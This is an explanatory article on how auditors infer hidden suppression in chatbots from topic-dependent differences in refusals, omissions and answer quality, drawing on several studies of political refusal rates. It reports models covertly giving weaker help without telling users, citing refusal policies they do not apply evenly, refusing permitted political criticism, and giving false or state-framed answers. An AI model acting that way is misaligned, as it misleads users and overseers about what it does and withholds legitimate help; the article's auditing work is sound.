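# Inferring Hidden Suppression in Language Models from Differences in Their Answers Across Topics

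## What a claim of hidden suppression asserts

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots and limit what they will write, publishing some of the limits but not necessarily all. An outsider who suspects an unpublished limit can rarely read the company's rules or look inside the model, so the evidence usually comes from the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot answers freely on one topic but refuses, dodges or does poor work on another, the outsider infers that a hidden rule explains the difference. Auditors are people who test for such differences systematically.

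Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-page leaflet criticising how Arden Foods, a supermarket chain, treats its warehouse staff, and the chatbot writes it. The user then asks for the same leaflet about a rival chain, Corran Foods, and the chatbot replies that it can't produce material targeting a specific company. The user posts both answers online and says the chatbot's maker is protecting Corran.

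That comment rolls five claims into one:

1. The answers differ.
2. The topic (Corran rather than Arden) causes the difference, not the wording of the request or chance.
3. The model could write the Corran leaflet but does not.
4. A restriction specific to Corran is responsible, not the model's ordinary caution.
5. Someone intended the restriction and did not disclose it.

Each step builds on the ones above it and needs more evidence than they do. Someone who is certain of step 1, and 90 percent sure of each of the four later steps given the steps before it, should be about 66 percent sure of the whole claim (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

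### What each step needs

A topic-dependent difference is a measured gap in refusal, completeness, accuracy or quality between a model's answers on two sets of topics. Refusals are the easiest to spot. But the chatbot might also have written the Corran leaflet and left out the tribunal ruling that any critic would put first. An answer that leaves out important facts is called a soft omission. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call outright refusal "hard censorship" and selective omission "soft censorship". Some responses are hard to classify as either refusals or answers. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes models that said they had no access to survey data and then gave a number.

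Two screenshots show that two answers differed once. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a leaflet on one try and a refusal on the next. The user may also have phrased the second request more aggressively. To show that the topic makes the difference, an auditor needs many repetitions and a control topic, which matches the suspected topic in every respect that matters except the suspected constraint. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came close by writing political requests about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. For Corran, the control would be another supermarket chain of similar size and fame, with a similar record of disputes. Real companies never match perfectly, and any remaining mismatch could explain the gap.

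Step 3 is the claim of suppression itself, that the model could give an answer but doesn't because something holds it back. This requires the model to have learned the answer, and a model that never learned anything about Corran's warehouses has nothing to hold back. A knowledge test checks whether a model has learned a fact that it leaves out of its normal answers, for example by asking which supermarket chain lost a particular tribunal case as part of a neutral quiz.

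Suppose the model passes and Corran is known for suing its critics. The refusal may then come from general caution, the tendency of a safety-trained model to refuse or hedge whenever a request looks risky, whatever its topic. This would still be suppression, since the model could write the leaflet and something stops it, but it would not be a hidden constraint. A hidden constraint is a rule, filter or trained tendency, not disclosed to users, that limits what a model says on a particular topic. Liu and colleagues make the same point about politics, where a refusal rate alone cannot distinguish a generally cautious model from one with specifically political restrictions.

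Auditors can use placebo requests to help test such a claim. These are requests on the suspected topic that the suspected constraint should not affect. For example, if an auditor suspects that the chatbot is banned from criticising Corran, they might ask it to proofread a paragraph about Corran's loyalty card. If it does that badly too, a ban on criticism can't be the whole explanation.

Answers are weakest as evidence of intent. Noels and colleagues note that intent is often impossible to assess in studies like theirs, so they use "censorship" without requiring it. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use the word more narrowly, for restrictions that a government mandates and companies implement. They caution that their comparison does not establish a causal link to regulation. A headline that a model "censors" a topic could therefore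 mean anything from step 1 to something beyond step 5.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a real test similar to the invented leaflet example. Ten models were asked to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about public authorities. They refused 34 percent of requests about places that punish such criticism and 14 percent of requests about places that do not, but the Board says it cannot determine the cause from the outputs. Asking the models for their reasons doesn't help much either, because some cited a policy against criticising any political leader, then wrote the flyer about a different leader without mentioning the policy.

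A restriction can also be partly disclosed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had released a model designed to give weaker help with some AI development work without telling the user in the conversation. Anthropic had described the limit in a 319-page safety document, but a user who received a weakened answer could not tell that it was weakened. Anthropic apologised within a day or so and made the limit visible. An auditor who calls a restriction hidden should say whether the published documents omit it or only the conversation does.

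### How a deployed model is made and served

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and filter a very large body of text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict that text as the training process adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. A difference in what the model says about the two companies can arise this early. If the text contains a thousand critical articles about Arden and six about Corran, the model will have far more to say against Arden.

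In post-training, developers then teach the model to behave in chosen ways by showing it example answers or rewarding it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. If the raters marked down attacks on companies with a reputation for suing, the model could learn to refuse the Corran leaflet even though no one wrote a rule about Corran.

The public uses a larger system built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Each added component is another place where the Corran request can go wrong. Whoever runs the service can place a system prompt, a set of instructions, before the user's message, and one line forbidding criticism of Corran would be enough. The service may be run by the developer or by a business that rents the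 model to build its own chatbot. Filters can also block the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user.

Routing means sending some requests to a different model or to altered settings, depending on their content. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes systems that pick a model before generating output, based only on properties of the request. Operators may do this to save money, to enforce a safety rule, or both. According to an Anthropic support page, its Fable models check every user request and may send risky ones to a less capable model, with a visible notice.

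The service can also change the model while it runs. The covert limit that Goldman reported worked this way. The blogger Simon Willison preserved the original wording, which listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" among the methods. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves most of the model unchanged.

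The same weights can thus give different answers in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights with two sets of safeguards. This makes open-weight models especially useful to an auditor, because anyone can download their parameters, run them without the provider's service and examine their internals. If a downloaded copy still refuses the Corran leaflet with no system prompt or filter, the provider's filters are not needed to explain the refusal. Liu and colleagues also point out that a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, whereas one in the weights applies wherever the model is run.

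### Which of these count as a constraint

A rough test is to imagine removing only the suspected cause. If the leaflet then appears, that cause was an active constraint. Causes that pass this test include a line in the system prompt, a filter keyed to Corran's name, a route that sends Corran requests to a weaker model, and a steering vector that switches on when Corran comes up. A router that sends every short writing task to a cheap model is not a constraint on Corran, even if the Corran request is one of those tasks.

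A gap in the training data is not hidden suppression, even when the gap has a political cause, because there is no constraint to remove. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left material about collective action largely absent from the Chinese text that developers train on. A model trained on such text may lack information because of censorship without any constraint on its answers.

Deliberate filtering is harder to classify. Suppose the developer secretly removed every critical article about Corran from the training text. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) lists filtering of the training text among the ways of enforcing censorship. That is a reasonable use of the word, since somebody intended the result and hid it. But the finished model has no answer to withhold, and a knowledge test would give the same result as for an unintended gap. The case therefore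 meets step 5 (intent) but not step 3 (suppression). An auditor could not detect the filtering from answers alone and would need the training data or the developer's records.

Whether trained refusals count as suppression is disputed. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) treat them as suppression in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They studied Qwen3, a family of open-weight Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones. They argue that the correct answers show the models possess knowledge they are "trained to suppress". On this view, post-training left the knowledge in place but made it harder for the models to express.

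A different view of post-training makes that picture less natural. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. The model learns these characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users then talk to. The paper contrasts two versions of this view. In one, the model has purposes of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes beyond that. If the second version is right, there need not be a speaker behind the Assistant who would have written the leaflet. Training produced an assistant that doesn't write such leaflets, much as it produced one that is polite, and few people would describe its politeness as the suppression of rude replies the base model could have generated.

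Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it doesn't rule out suppression, because the character that training selects could be one that knows about the tribunal ruling and withholds it. The disagreement is largely about whether "could answer" refers to the weights or to the assistant that users meet. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the missing answer was obtained. If the unmodified assistant gives it in one try out of twenty, that is good evidence that the assistant has the answer and usually withholds it. An answer that appears only after further training is weaker evidence, because the training may have produced a different assistant or taught it the answer. On either view, a trained refusal that is specific to Corran and undisclosed fits the definition of a hidden constraint given above, though whether it withholds anything remains in dispute.

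### The rival explanations

An auditor has to address the alternative explanations before attributing the Corran refusal to a hidden constraint. In the last row of the table, the restriction exists but is not hidden.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce the Corran refusal | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model picks words partly at random, and this try happened to end in a refusal | Over many fresh conversations, both companies draw refusals equally often |
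| Wording | The second request was blunter than the first | The gap disappears when the company's name is the only change |
| Missing knowledge | The model learned little about Corran | The model fails a knowledge test on Corran but writes the leaflet once the user supplies the facts |
| Slanted training text | Most of the text about Corran was the company's own publicity | The base model shows the same slant before any post-training |
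| General caution | Corran sues its critics, so the request looks risky | Other companies that sue their critics draw the same refusal |
| Weak ability | The model handles this company or this kind of business badly | Placebo requests about Corran come out badly too |
| Commercial aims | The developer tuned the model to please users who mostly like Corran | Harmless questions about Corran show a similar gap in tone and detail |
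| Routing to save money | The request went to a cheaper, more timid model | Refusals follow the length or type of task, whichever company it names |
| Faults and updates | The service failed or changed between the two requests | The gap disappears when the auditor sends both requests in random order over the same hours |
| A disclosed rule | The operator openly bans leaflets about companies in litigation | The published terms, or a notice in the chat, state the rule |

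Several of these can be true at once, so a test of one rival explanation should measure how much of the gap it accounts for. When Pan and Xu compared Chinese and English versions of the same questions, the models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the training text played a part, but that difference was much smaller than the one between models from China and models from elsewhere. Training text could explain some of the gap between the two groups of models, but most of it needed another explanation.

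## Choosing the topics, requests and wording to compare

An auditor can deal with several of these rival explanations before sending any requests, by choosing carefully what to compare. To do this, the auditor writes down the hypothesis, builds templates in which only the topic changes, chooses control topics, adds placebo requests, paraphrases every template, and plans to send each prompt (the text that goes to the model) several times in fresh conversations.

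### Fixing the hypothesis

For the supermarket example, the hypothesis might be that the chatbot refuses to criticise Corran Foods more often than it refuses to criticise comparable chains, but handles other requests about Corran normally. This specifies the suspected topic, the kind of request, the direction of the gap and the requests that should show no gap.

The auditor should write down the planned comparison before collecting any answers, because an audit offers many possible comparisons. If the chatbot treats twenty chains identically and the auditor tests each one at the usual 5 percent threshold, on average one chain will show a statistically significant gap by chance. An auditor who thinks of a reason for that gap after seeing it needs new answers to test the idea.

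A theory of who would want the restriction makes the hypothesis more specific. Liu and colleagues started from research on Chinese censorship, which had found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but suppress posts that could help people organise. They predicted that models from Chinese developers would refuse to help with organising more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers support the government. A model that only avoids anti-government content would probably not show this difference among pro-government requests. As predicted, the models refused 53.7 percent of pro-government requests that involved mobilising other people, compared with 23.6 percent of those that only expressed a view.

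### Templates and control topics

A template is a request with a slot for the topic, such as "Write a one-page leaflet criticising how {company} treats its warehouse staff." The auditor puts each company's name into the slot and changes nothing else.

Templates let researchers test many topics and many kinds of request at once. *IssueBench* (2025) took 3,900 templates and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots and combined them into 2.49 million prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) adapted 77 of the templates for the Swedish election and combined them with 107 issues, each framed in three ways, to make 24,717 prompts per model. Its researchers chose templates they judged suitable for political writing, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs, so the results apply to those tasks rather than to everything a Swedish voter might ask.

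The study by Liu and colleagues is much smaller but controls the wording more tightly. They varied the setting, whether a request was to organise people or only to express an opinion, and whether it supported or opposed the government, across 18 topics (18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 requests). To change the setting, they replaced Beijing and Shanghai with Washington and Atlanta, or with the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven. Every request concerned lawful, nonviolent activity, so violence could not explain a refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests that each group of models refused in English.

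| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The invented place tests whether naming any location makes a model cautious. Naming it made little difference. The same models answered all three versions, so their overall level of caution cannot have produced the gap between China and the other places.

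A looser comparison in the same study gave much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity, and found that the Chinese models' extra refusals were more common in the political set, by 18.4 percentage points. But when they shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models, 24 percent of the arrangements gave a result at least as large, and leaving out two of the American models turned the estimate slightly negative.

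Even in a near-perfect template, replacing Atlanta with Shanghai also changes everything the model associates with the city, including what might happen to someone who organises a petition there. This could matter, because the American models also refused more often when the setting was China. If caution about China affects both groups similarly, it would account for about 23 points of the Chinese models' 62-point difference, leaving 39 to explain.

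No rival chain will match Corran in every respect, so the auditor should use several controls, such as a chain that also sues its critics, a chain with about as much press coverage as Corran, and an invented chain with no reputation.

### Placebo requests

Controls change the topic and keep the request, while placebos do the reverse. Placebos are most useful when they resemble the original request closely, because a refusal then points to whatever the two have in common. An auditor of the Corran chatbot could use these:

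| Request about Corran | What a ban on criticism predicts | What else a refusal could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A leaflet criticising its treatment of warehouse staff | Many refusals | Several things, hence the other rows |
| A leaflet praising its treatment of warehouse staff | Few refusals | The model avoids the labour dispute altogether |
| A leaflet announcing new opening hours | Few refusals | The company's name or the leaflet format is enough to trigger a refusal |
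| A summary of its latest annual report | Few refusals | The model avoids the company altogether |

Liu and colleagues included 12 placebos about apolitical activities. The Chinese models refused requests to organise something apolitical 8 percentage points more often than similar requests that didn't involve organising. For political requests, the difference was 27.1 points. A general tendency to refuse requests about organising could therefore explain perhaps a third of the political effect, although 12 placebos are too few to estimate that share precisely.

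A placebo's refusal rate must also be low enough to rise. If a model refuses nearly every request of some kind, whatever the topic, comparing those requests across topics can't reveal a restriction that raises refusals on one topic.

### How far wording alone moves the answers

This care is needed mainly because wording can have large effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) studied harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing a different word in the prompt changed it by at most 2 points. The researchers found the influential word by examining the models' internal activity, so a casual rewording would usually have a smaller effect. But an auditor who sees only the answers can't easily tell which word that is. Zhang and colleagues advise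 evaluators to control the vocabulary of their prompts.

The amount of background in a request can matter even more. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to a range of models. Google's Gemini refused 98 percent of the German questions in a brief form and 13 percent when the prompt included full context. xAI's Grok showed the opposite effect. It refused 22 to 27 percent of the German questions and 50 to 73 percent of the French ones in the two longer forms, but under 9 percent elsewhere. An auditor who adds background to one topic but not another could therefore create or hide a large gap in refusal rates, and could not predict which.

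Refusals also depend on the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt assigns them an identity such as "a Muslim person", and they also varied the task and the phrasing. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate was 1.4 percent for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6 percent for rating politeness and 14.7 percent for rating offensiveness. Models refused open-ended prompts more often than prompts that demanded a label. The researchers concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of the identities, and warned against attributing a result to the factor under study when the choice of task or model caused it. Most of the refusals came from a few older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the warning applies to any audit that uses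 a single kind of task.

Wording can also change the quality of answers, though researchers disagree about how much. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics and knowledge questions without changing the correct answers. The model Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems as originally written, but it got every version right for only 38.2 percent of them. The lower figure is a worst case, because questions in the study had about 20 rewordings on average and one wrong answer counted as a failure. Some rewordings also went well beyond synonyms, for example by recasting a problem for an artist or a farmer.

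In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring software that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. They tested seven models with 12 templates. For one model, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point once a second model judged the meaning of each answer. Rigid scoring cannot explain the results of Thakur and colleagues, who already used a model as the judge. The two studies more likely disagree because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. An auditor comparing the quality of work on two topics should keep both the question and the instructions fixed, and use scoring that accepts a good answer in any form.

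### Paraphrasing and repeating

With a fixed template, both topics appear with the same blunt phrase, so bluntness alone can't produce a gap. But the phrase can still affect the topics differently. For example, the model may treat "exposing" a company as riskier when the company is Corran. The auditor therefore writes several paraphrases of each template, puts every topic into each one and calculates a separate gap for each paraphrase. Gaps of 28, 31 and 33 points across three paraphrases would suggest that the topic matters however the request is worded. Gaps of 80, 9 and 3 have the same average but suggest that most of the effect depends on one phrase.

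*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports such a check. Models had refused more when a prompt opened by claiming legal authority, such as a lawyer's or a supreme court's. The researchers rewrote these openings at the same length and in the same style, then retested them on 200 requests. Llama refused almost the same number with both versions of the lawyer's opening (11 and 12), while Apertus's refusals rose from 34 to 57. The openings still raised refusals well above the level without them, so the finding held, but the size of the effect depended on the phrasing.

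Paraphrases need vetting because a careless one changes the request. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of dilemmas such as a watercolour and a spaniel both left out in the rain, had two judges assess each rewrite on four points: whether it kept the meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read as natural English and really changed the wording. A single objection excluded a rewrite. The researchers chose which rewrites to keep without looking at the tested models' answers, so they could not select, even by accident, the versions that favoured their hypothesis. On 262 matched prompts and four models, they detected no reliable shift in the choices. Rewording therefore does not necessarily change a model's choices, and an auditor has to measure its effect for the requests at hand.

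The last part of the procedure is to repeat each request, because a model's answer can change from one try to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got different verdicts on different tries, such as a refusal once and partial help another time. At temperature 1.0, a common default, the verdict changed within five tries for 12 to 24 percent of requests. Some of these changes came from the model that scored the answers, but far from all.

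For one of the models, Larsen found that a single try at that temperature matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3 percent of the time. If tries are independent, two screenshots would both be representative about 82 percent of the time (0.903²), so nearly one pair in five would mislead. Verdicts flipped more often on borderline requests than on plainly harmful ones, and a leaflet criticising a company may well be borderline. Each try should start a new conversation, because a refusal earlier in a conversation can influence the next answer. The next stage covers how many tries an audit needs and how to count them.

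### The Oversight Board's study

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study follows much of this procedure. It tested the hypothesis that models refuse political criticism more often when it concerns a place that punishes such criticism. The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it named four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Including both the office and the person made the results depend less on how famous a particular leader is.

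Seven templates covered three kinds of request. Two asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence.

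In March 2026, the Board sent every combination to 10 models five times, for a total of 14,000 requests (10 models × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 7 templates × 5 repeats). Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 answers. The Board sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, set the temperature to 1.0 and switched off the content filters of the cloud services that hosted the models. In a short system prompt, it told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

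These conditions test the models, not the products built on them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, opened by describing which pamphlets "Anthropic's chatbot" would write, but the Board says its study does not simulate the experience of using chatbots through apps or websites.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that refusals of requests for flyers and limericks rose from 14 percent for permissive jurisdictions to 34 percent for restrictive ones, and reached 45 percent for China. The Board's statistical analysis gives an odds ratio of 8.63, with an interval from 2.75 to 27.10. The overall percentages give a ratio of only about 3, since the odds of refusal (refusals divided by compliant answers) are about 0.52 at 34 percent and about 0.16 at 14 percent. The Board's figure is larger because its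 analysis allows for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, whereas the overall percentages mix models that never refuse with models that often do. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covers only ten jurisdictions.

Opinion requests can serve as a placebo when testing for a restriction on criticism. Models refused 41 percent of them for both restrictive and permissive jurisdictions, so mentioning a restrictive country does not by itself raise refusals overall. But the placebo is imperfect, because answering "no" when asked whether a president has done a good job is a criticism. The equal totals also don't show that two models had gaps in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more opinion requests about permissive jurisdictions than about restrictive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro refused fewer.

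When models did answer, they were also more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and to advise against protesting restrictive ones. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed both differences.

Requests involving violence make a poor placebo because the models refused almost all of them, 94 percent for permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent for restrictive ones. Starting from 94 percent, even an effect as large as the one for flyers and limericks would raise the rate only to about 99 percent. Two models refused only about 73 percent each, which left more room for a difference to appear. One of them, Grok 4 Fast, refused 61 percent of the violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 89 percent of those about restrictive ones. A flyer for a museum's open day or a limerick about the weather would have been a better placebo. Models should rarely refuse either,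 so any extra refusals for Saudi Arabia or Thailand would be easy to detect.

**Differences between models.** The average conceals very different behaviour. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks combined:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
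| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refuses fairly often, but its refusal rate barely changes with the jurisdiction. Comparing overall refusal rates would make it look more restrictive than Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate varies widely between jurisdictions. Google makes both Gemini models, so a company rule against criticising certain governments would fit these results only if Google applied it to just one of them.

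A change to the system prompt may explain Grok's zeros. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks how models handle requests for controversial speech, had earlier found that Grok 4 Fast refused unusually often for an xAI model. The company then changed the system prompt it adds to requests, and the version that the Board later tested rose from 77.9 to 97.9 percent on SpeechMap's measure. The Board reached Grok through Microsoft's cloud, so it is unclear whether the change applied there. A refusal rate can move by 20 points without retraining, so an audit should record the dates, versions and settings it used.

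Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks in both groups of jurisdictions. The exceptions were the two models that refused neither and DeepSeek-R1, which refused slightly more limericks than flyers about permissive jurisdictions. The templates differ in more than format, because the flyer request also begins by announcing a protest. Still, the result fits the more controlled test by Liu and colleagues, in which organising raised refusals by 27.1 points among Chinese models and 14.5 points among American ones.

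The Board classed Taiwan as permissive, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of the requests for criticism of Taiwanese authorities, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5 and 7.5 percent. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, so its own laws can't be the reason. Perhaps these models treat anything close to the dispute with China as sensitive. But this explanation came after the results, and each Taiwan figure is based on eight distinct prompts, each sent five times. Testing it would take new requests, ideally about other places in territorial disputes.

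**Policies that models cited.** Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia and Xi Jinping. It also refused four of five against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, and in one of those refusals wrote, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Xi, it claimed not to criticise world leaders, but it wrote every flyer against Trump. These results show that neither model applied its stated policy evenly, but they don't show how it decided which requests to refuse.

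The results for individual leaders also support the legal hypothesis less clearly than the averages do. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote all five flyers against Erdogan, although Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. Llama wrote four of five against the Saudi crown prince but none against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. If enforced laws were the whole explanation, the results for Turkey should be closer to those for Thailand.

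**What else differs between the jurisdictions.** The Board names training data, the later shaping of behaviour and deliberate restrictions as possible causes of the gap, without choosing between them. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, writes that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Freedom House, an organisation that rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive jurisdictions as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free". The two groups therefore differ in many ways besides enforced speech laws, such as how elections work and how police treat demonstrators, which makes the cause of the gap harder to identify.

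Danger to protesters is probably the strongest rival explanation to suppression. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57 percent of their answers mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but concern for the user's safety would produce the same pattern as a ban on criticism. The flyer template makes the two harder to tell apart because it places the protest inside the jurisdiction ("There is a protest in {jurisdiction}."). The Board worries that a demonstrator in Brisbane might fail to get help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompts described protests in those countries and never mentioned Brisbane.

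The amount of available text could also affect the answers. The internet has far more English-language criticism of Donald Trump than of King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia, so a model has more examples to follow and may have learned that criticism of Trump is ordinary. Including offices as well as names does little to reduce this difference, because "the King of Cambodia" is no more familiar than Sihamoni's name.

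A follow-up study could separate some of these explanations with small changes to the design. Moving the protest to Brisbane would keep the target and remove most of the physical danger. Adding little-known leaders of small democracies would show whether obscurity alone leads to refusals. The Board's permissive group includes both places with no laws against criticism and places that don't enforce the laws they have, so comparing the two would show whether an unenforced law makes any difference by itself. The Board also used one wording for each template, so the 14 and 34 percent come from two English sentences. Testing half a dozen paraphrases of each would show how much the gap depends on the wording.

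## Scoring the answers and measuring uncertainty

After collecting the answers, the auditor has to classify each one. Most audits begin with refusals, but a chatbot could withhold information about Corran Foods in several other ways, some of which look like ordinary answers.

| Type of response | Example for Corran | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The service returns an error code and no text | Check the log of failed requests |
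| Canned denial | The same sentence follows many different questions | Count identical responses |
| Generated refusal | The model declines in words that vary | Read for meaning |
| Deflection | Asked about warehouse staff, the model describes a training scheme for managers | Check whether the reply addresses the question |
| Soft omission | A full account of the dispute leaves out the tribunal ruling | Compare with a list of facts that a good answer needs |
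| False statement | The model writes that Corran won the case | Compare with the court record |
| Brevity | Two sentences on Corran, two pages on Arden | Count words |

It helps to distinguish errors, canned denials and generated refusals because they may come from different parts of the service. Noels and colleagues assume that filters around the model produce the errors and canned denials, and that the model's training produces the generated refusals. This is a reasonable guess, but a canned denial can also come from a system prompt that dictates the exact wording, or from a model that has learned a stock phrase.

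### Why keyword matching misses evasions

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This works fairly well on ordinary safety tests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90 percent of responses, and a trained classifier agreed on 96 percent.

Political evasions are harder to catch. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, found that phrase matching did not work for the Chinese models they studied. They wrote instructions describing twelve kinds of refusal, including feigned ignorance, extreme vagueness, moral lecturing and praise for officials in place of an answer. A keyword search for apologies would miss one of their examples, in which the answer to a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square during 1989 describes the New Year lanterns,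 the dancers and 50 types of dumpling but never mentions the protests.

Their definition is very broad, since it also covers false statements and garbled text. A refusal rate based on it can't be compared with one that counts only plain refusals, so an auditor should score each type of response separately. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read Chinese-language answers to politically sensitive questions and found that Qwen had answered every one, 94 percent of them with the Communist Party's framing. A refusal rate alone would miss that framing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) therefore scores refusal and state-aligned framing separately, so that a drop in refusals doesn't appear as an improvement in framing.

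Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers and sorted them into refutation (disputing the question's premise), avoidance and fabrication. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China. Some of these errors could be due to ignorance, and ruling that out requires a knowledge test.

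### A study of refusals and omissions

Noels and colleagues measured refusals and omissions in 14 models: seven American, three Chinese (DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan), two Russian (GigaChat and YandexGPT), one French and one Israeli. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported, and analysed 156,486 answers.

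To measure hard censorship, they counted errors and canned denials, then had another language model compare each remaining answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and label the answer a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Refusals made up 3.3 percent of all answers. Another 8.8 percent were mismatches, which the researchers excluded as hallucinations because they thought a provider was unlikely to make its model invent things. They would have excluded the answer about the Japanese scientist for the same reason, whereas Pan and Xu take the opposite view of fabrication.

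To measure soft censorship, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each valid description. It recorded whether the text credited the person with advancing, or accused them of harming, each item on three lists: the UN's development goals, human rights and international crimes. If at least 80 percent of the models that validly described a person mentioned an item, the researchers expected every model to mention it and counted any omission as soft censorship.

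Several models refused questions about figures from their own country most often. The Russian models did this for people born in Russia, and also had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. But Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, and many models showed no clear tendency to protect their own country's figures. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Wenxiaoyan gave canned denials.

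Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out items that other models mentioned, so an audit of refusals alone would have missed this. But the evidence for omissions is much weaker than the evidence for refusals. For crimes, the models reached the 80 percent consensus on only 9 of 57 figures born in China, so one figure changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. The three models with high omission rates (Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude) also wrote the shortest answers, less than half as long as DeepSeek's on average, so they may leave out more about everyone.

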